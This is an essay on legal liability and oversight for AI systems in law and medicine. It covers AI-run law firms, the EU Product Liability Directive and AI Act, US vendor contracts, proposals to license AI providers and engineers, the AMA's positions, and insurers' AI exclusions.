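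Robbie (2026), in *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first*, wrote that no lawyer had overseen the pre-trial work. If that means only that no lawyer read the documents in this case, it may be consistent with Mazur, which allows a solicitor to supervise routine claims through systems and samples. But if no solicitor was directing the work at all, the named solicitors would face serious questions from the SRA.

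One win is also poor evidence of quality, since the consultant may have had a good case. Better evidence would be how many of Garfield's claims courts reject and how many people it pursues for money they do not owe. Those people are not its clients and never agreed to let an AI system handle the dispute.

A second firm, Lawfairy, has followed. Rose (2026) reports in *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm* that it completed its first consumer case in November, helping a Swiss national get a UK visa. An SRA spokesperson told the International Bar Association's *Future of law* that the regulator had authorised Lawfairy "in the same way we authorise any law firm". AI-based firms can therefore operate in England without a separate AI licence.

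### The vendor under the EU's new product liability law

A person injured by a faulty product in the European Union must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was careless. The original 1985 directive left it unclear whether software was a product. The revised Product Liability Directive defines software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. EU countries must apply the new rules to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and the old rules still cover earlier ones.

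Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. For software, a court can consider how the product learns after release, and the maker stays liable for defects in updates it controls. The directive also makes it easier to prove a case involving an opaque system. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the maker refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

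The most important rule for human review is that when a product's defect and a third party's failure together cause an injury, the maker owes the injured person full compensation. Suppose the lisinopril patient lived in Ireland, and a court found that a renewal system with no question about kidney tests was defective. The developer could not reduce her compensation by arguing that the doctor should have telephoned her clinic. It could only try to recover part of the money from the doctor or the clinic afterwards. Contract terms could not exclude or limit her claim either.

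The developer could still argue that its system was meant for doctors who had the laboratory results, and so was not defective. But according to the directive's preamble, listing a product's dangers is not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe. A maker also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Individual countries may remove this defence, and it is unlikely to help when the defect is a missing question about kidneys.

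It is harder to say whether bad advice counts as a defect. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader suffered a toxic reaction, but the court held that the wrong information did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive also excludes information as such. A language model's wrong answer looks like information to the reader, but it comes from software, which the directive covers, so courts will have to decide whether to treat it as information or as a defect in the software.

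The directive is much less useful to a law firm's client, because it covers death, injury, property damage and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. Someone who loses a lawsuit because of an invented citation would have to sue the lawyers.

### American vendors and their contracts

American law gives vendors more ways to avoid liability. Courts have often treated software as a service or as information, to which strict product liability does not apply. In May 2025, however, a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim over a chatbot app to proceed. Many states also bar product claims for purely financial loss. Under the "learned intermediary" rule, the maker of a prescription drug or medical device can usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor. If courts extended this rule to the renewal system, a line in the manual about missing laboratory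 results might defeat the patient's claim that nobody warned her.

Contracts can shift responsibility further. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama about a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer avoided liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. That clause is the first substitution claim, written into a contract by the party that benefits from it. Patients are not normally parties to such agreements, so they cannot negotiate them.

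Other contracts contain indemnity clauses, in which one side promises to cover the other's losses. A clinic that signs one in the vendor's favour may have to pay for the vendor's design faults. This gives the vendor, the only party able to fix those faults, less reason to do so. A large hospital chain can refuse such a clause more easily than a small practice.

Courts may be turning against vendors. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that judges across the United States are starting to hold the companies behind AI systems, both those that build them and those that put them to use, responsible for how the systems behave.

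### The organisation using the system under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and systems that help decide who gets a job or public benefits. Most tools that law firms use for research and drafting fall outside this category.

Article 14 applies mainly to the company that develops the system, which must design it so that people can oversee it effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, decide not to use it, and stop the system. For certain uses of remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

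Article 26 covers the organisation using the system, which the Act calls the deployer. The deployer must follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, suspend it if it appears dangerous, report serious incidents and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. It must also make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

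The duty about input data is the most likely to have helped the lisinopril patient. Telling doctors about automation bias would not have shown them her kidney test, and training did not fully protect the doctors in the Pakistani trial. The Act does not specify how much time an overseer needs per case, or require the deployer to measure how many errors its overseers catch. A clinic could argue that a trained doctor with a stop button is enough, and a regulator could answer that the required support includes time.

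McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says who the human overseer is, how to do the job or how to enforce it. The complaint about enforcement is too harsh, since a deployer that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. But McClune gives a good example of why merely appointing an overseer achieves little. Contractors hired to grade the answers of OpenAI's models reportedly lost their jobs for having AI do the grading.

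The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Until then, a European hospital's duties to oversee its diagnostic AI come mainly from medical device law, national law and professional rules.

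The Act also does not compensate anyone. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to help people sue over AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Still, under the Product Liability Directive, courts presume that a system was defective if an injured patient shows that it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury. Once Article 14 applies, a developer that made its system impossible to oversee could therefore be in a weak position in court.

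### A licence for the AI provider

The Cicero Institute, an American policy group founded by the investor Joe Lonsdale, wants states to license companies that provide medical care through AI. *The AI Clinical Services Act*, the institute's summary of its model bill for state legislatures, says that if an AI acts like a doctor, the state should license, insure and regulate it like one. The institute argues that this would help rural patients who wait months for a specialist, and that people already use consumer apps with no oversight.

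Under the scheme in that summary, the licence depends on how independent the system is and how serious the condition is. A system that renews prescriptions for blood-pressure pills under human supervision would need a level 2 authorisation, and one that renews them alone would need level 3. Providers would carry malpractice insurance, report on their performance every year and monitor whether their models were getting worse.

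The institute posted version 2.1 on 25 September 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), a commentary by the physician Azra Bihorac, sets out its terms. A company starts with a two-year provisional licence and moves to a full one when its performance meets or exceeds that of "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". If the state does not decide on the application within 90 days, the company automatically gets the provisional licence on its own sworn statement. A patient who relies on the service legally has a provider-patient relationship with it, so the company owes duties of care.

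A patient harmed by a licensed AI provider would know whom to sue, without having to work out whether the doctor, the clinic or the developer made the mistake. The company would also control the questionnaire, the data and the decision, so it could prevent more errors than a doctor reviewing a queue of drafts.

The 90-day default is harder to defend. A deadline stops a medical board from blocking competitors by never deciding, but the state could instead prevent this by letting the company appeal to a court or by refunding its fee. Granting the licence by default means that a short-staffed regulator approves applications it had no time to read. The same can happen in a reviewer's queue, but here each approval lets through a whole service. The Cicero Institute's earlier text from August, the *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), was milder on this point, at least as summarised, because it guaranteed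 a final decision within 90 days.

The performance standard leaves much open. "Reasonably prudent" comes from negligence law, where a court asks whether someone took proper care of one patient. A licensing test has to compare error rates over many patients, and a system can beat doctors on average while doing badly for some groups, such as people with failing kidneys. The test also needs many cases. If careful doctors made a harmful mistake in one renewal in 1,000, a company would need about 3,000 renewals without a harmful mistake to be 95 per cent confident that its system was no worse, and someone would have to follow those patients to find out whether they were harmed.

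Version 2.1 also requires two-thirds of a governor-appointed advisory board to approve any rule that materially restricts what AI providers may do, and it bars other licensing boards from restricting reliance on these services. It caps damages for pain and other non-financial harm for companies in the trial programme, so patients who use the least proven systems could receive less for such harm than other patients.

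The doctor each company names as medical director would have no "per-se professional liability" for the AI system's outputs. Bihorac objects that this shields the only physician in the structure. The protection is reasonable if it only means that the director is not automatically liable for thousands of decisions they never saw. Automatic liability would make the director a moral crumple zone, blamed for failures they had little control over. The director should still answer for their own conduct, such as ignoring a report that the system never asks about kidneys.

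Legislators have not yet accepted the idea, and earlier versions failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026. Iowa's bill, *House Study Bill 766*, would have created a "board of autonomous medical practice". The American Legislative Exchange Council, a group of mostly conservative state legislators, has published a similar draft, the *Clinical AI Services Act*, so more states may consider it in 2027.

Some academics want a licence with more checking after approval. HealthExec's *Call gets louder to license medical GenAI like any human healthcare professional* reports that Eric Bressman, a hospital doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, and his colleagues argued for this in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, published by Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute, includes a comparison in which a licensed system would repeat updated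 tests every year, and each hospital could restrict it or switch it off if it missed local targets. Cicero's scheme also has annual reports, but a company that reports its own results has an interest in making them look good.

### The American Medical Association's answer

In the autumn of 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest American doctors' organisation, published three documents in response to the spread of clinical AI. On 13 October it published a framework for AI agents that take over clinical tasks. According to *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026), the framework sets out four questions, including what an agent may do and who is responsible for it. Bihorac quotes the framework's principle that clinical authority "should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance".

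That is close to Cicero's performance standard, but the AMA differs on what a licence means. A footnote defines the licence as permission for an AI system to operate in a defined clinical role, "not licensure to practice medicine". The AMA repeated the point in November in *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*. AMA policy already required such tools to work within a team led by a physician, according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*.

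The AMA's brief on liability, published on 29 October, would divide responsibility according to "each party's authority, access to information, and ability to prevent or mitigate harm". Developers would answer for the design, health systems for where and how they use it, and doctors for the judgement they can meaningfully exercise. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's argument that doctors should not have to stand between AI and patient harm when so much is outside their control. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the brief also criticises vendors' indemnity clauses.

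This test is sensible and gives a clear result for the lisinopril renewal. The doctor had the authority to refuse but lacked the information, which the clinic and the developer could each have supplied. The AMA's own example is a plausible recommendation, based on incomplete laboratory results, that a doctor may be unable to verify.

Dividing responsibility among three parties can still leave the patient worse off if each blames the other two. One remedy is to let her recover full damages from any party at fault and have those at fault divide the cost among themselves. The EU directive does this when several makers are liable, but many American states have restricted it.

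In November the AMA went further and called for laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations, and hospitals and insurers to be held responsible for harmful errors by tools they force doctors to use. The proposal on hospitals and insurers is the strongest, because a doctor who cannot reject a tool has little control over its mistakes.

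The words "as intended" could undo much of the protection. A vendor can write in its manual that the doctor must verify every output, and any doctor who misses an error has then failed to use the product as intended. But a broad shield would give doctors less reason to open the file, even when doing so would reveal the error. The AMA represents doctors, and its proposals favour them. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers to monitor the systems. The device makers' trade group AdvaMed wants regulators to avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

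### Licensing the engineers

Chinmayi Sharma (2025), a law professor, would place responsibility earlier, with the people who build AI. *AI's Hippocratic Oath* proposes that engineers should need a licence to build commercial AI products. They would have to complete standard training and follow binding technical and ethical rules, and could lose their livelihood for falling below a minimum standard of care. Sharma's main example is the hundreds of AI tools that developers produced in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. Hospitals were already using some of them, but reviews found basic errors in how the tools had been trained and tested, and concluded that none was ready for patients.

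A licence would give an engineer a reason to refuse an employer's order to release a bad product, and the employer could not replace them with someone unlicensed. NSPE, the engineers' society, similarly holds in a position statement that people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI with a direct impact on public safety should meet the standards of professional engineering licensure. The Irish proposal for licensed "AI Architects" is based on the same idea.

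The comparison with bridges has limits. A structural engineer can calculate whether a beam will hold, but no one can yet calculate whether a language model will leave out a kidney test, so the profession would first have to agree on what counts as competent work. Hundreds of people may also work on one model, so the engineer who signed for it could be as remote from most of the decisions as a doctor approving renewals.

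American engineering rules have also been less strict for products than for buildings. Most states exempt engineers who work for manufacturers, so the designers of cars and aircraft often need no licence. NCEES, the licensing boards' national body, introduced a professional examination for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Few engineers will take an examination that employers do not require, so Sharma's plan would depend on legislation. The plan would probably work best for narrow safety-critical products, where one engineer can know the system well enough to answer for it.

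### What insurers will cover

All these schemes rely on someone being able to pay, usually an insurer. Some insurers are moving to exclude claims involving AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the American market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover professional errors and company directors. A clinic could therefore be fully liable for an AI error and have no insurance cover for it.

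Insurers worry less about how often AI fails than about one failure affecting many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 clinics, each with a 1 per cent chance of a $1 million claim in any year. If the claims are unrelated, the insurer can expect to pay about $10 million a year, and to receive more than 20 claims in fewer than one year in 500. If all the clinics use the same system and a single flaw triggers all the claims together, the average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other.

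In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering cover through insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The policy could pay if, for example, a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95 to 85 per cent. Under such a policy, someone has to measure the tool's accuracy at the start and again after a loss, which many clinics and law firms have never done themselves.

Regulators can also require insurance against AI errors, as Utah does for companies in its pilot that do not self-insure. English law firms must buy insurance on the SRA's minimum terms, which permit only a short list of exclusions that does not include AI. If Garfield negligently loses a client's claim, its insurer cannot refuse to pay the client just because software drafted the documents.
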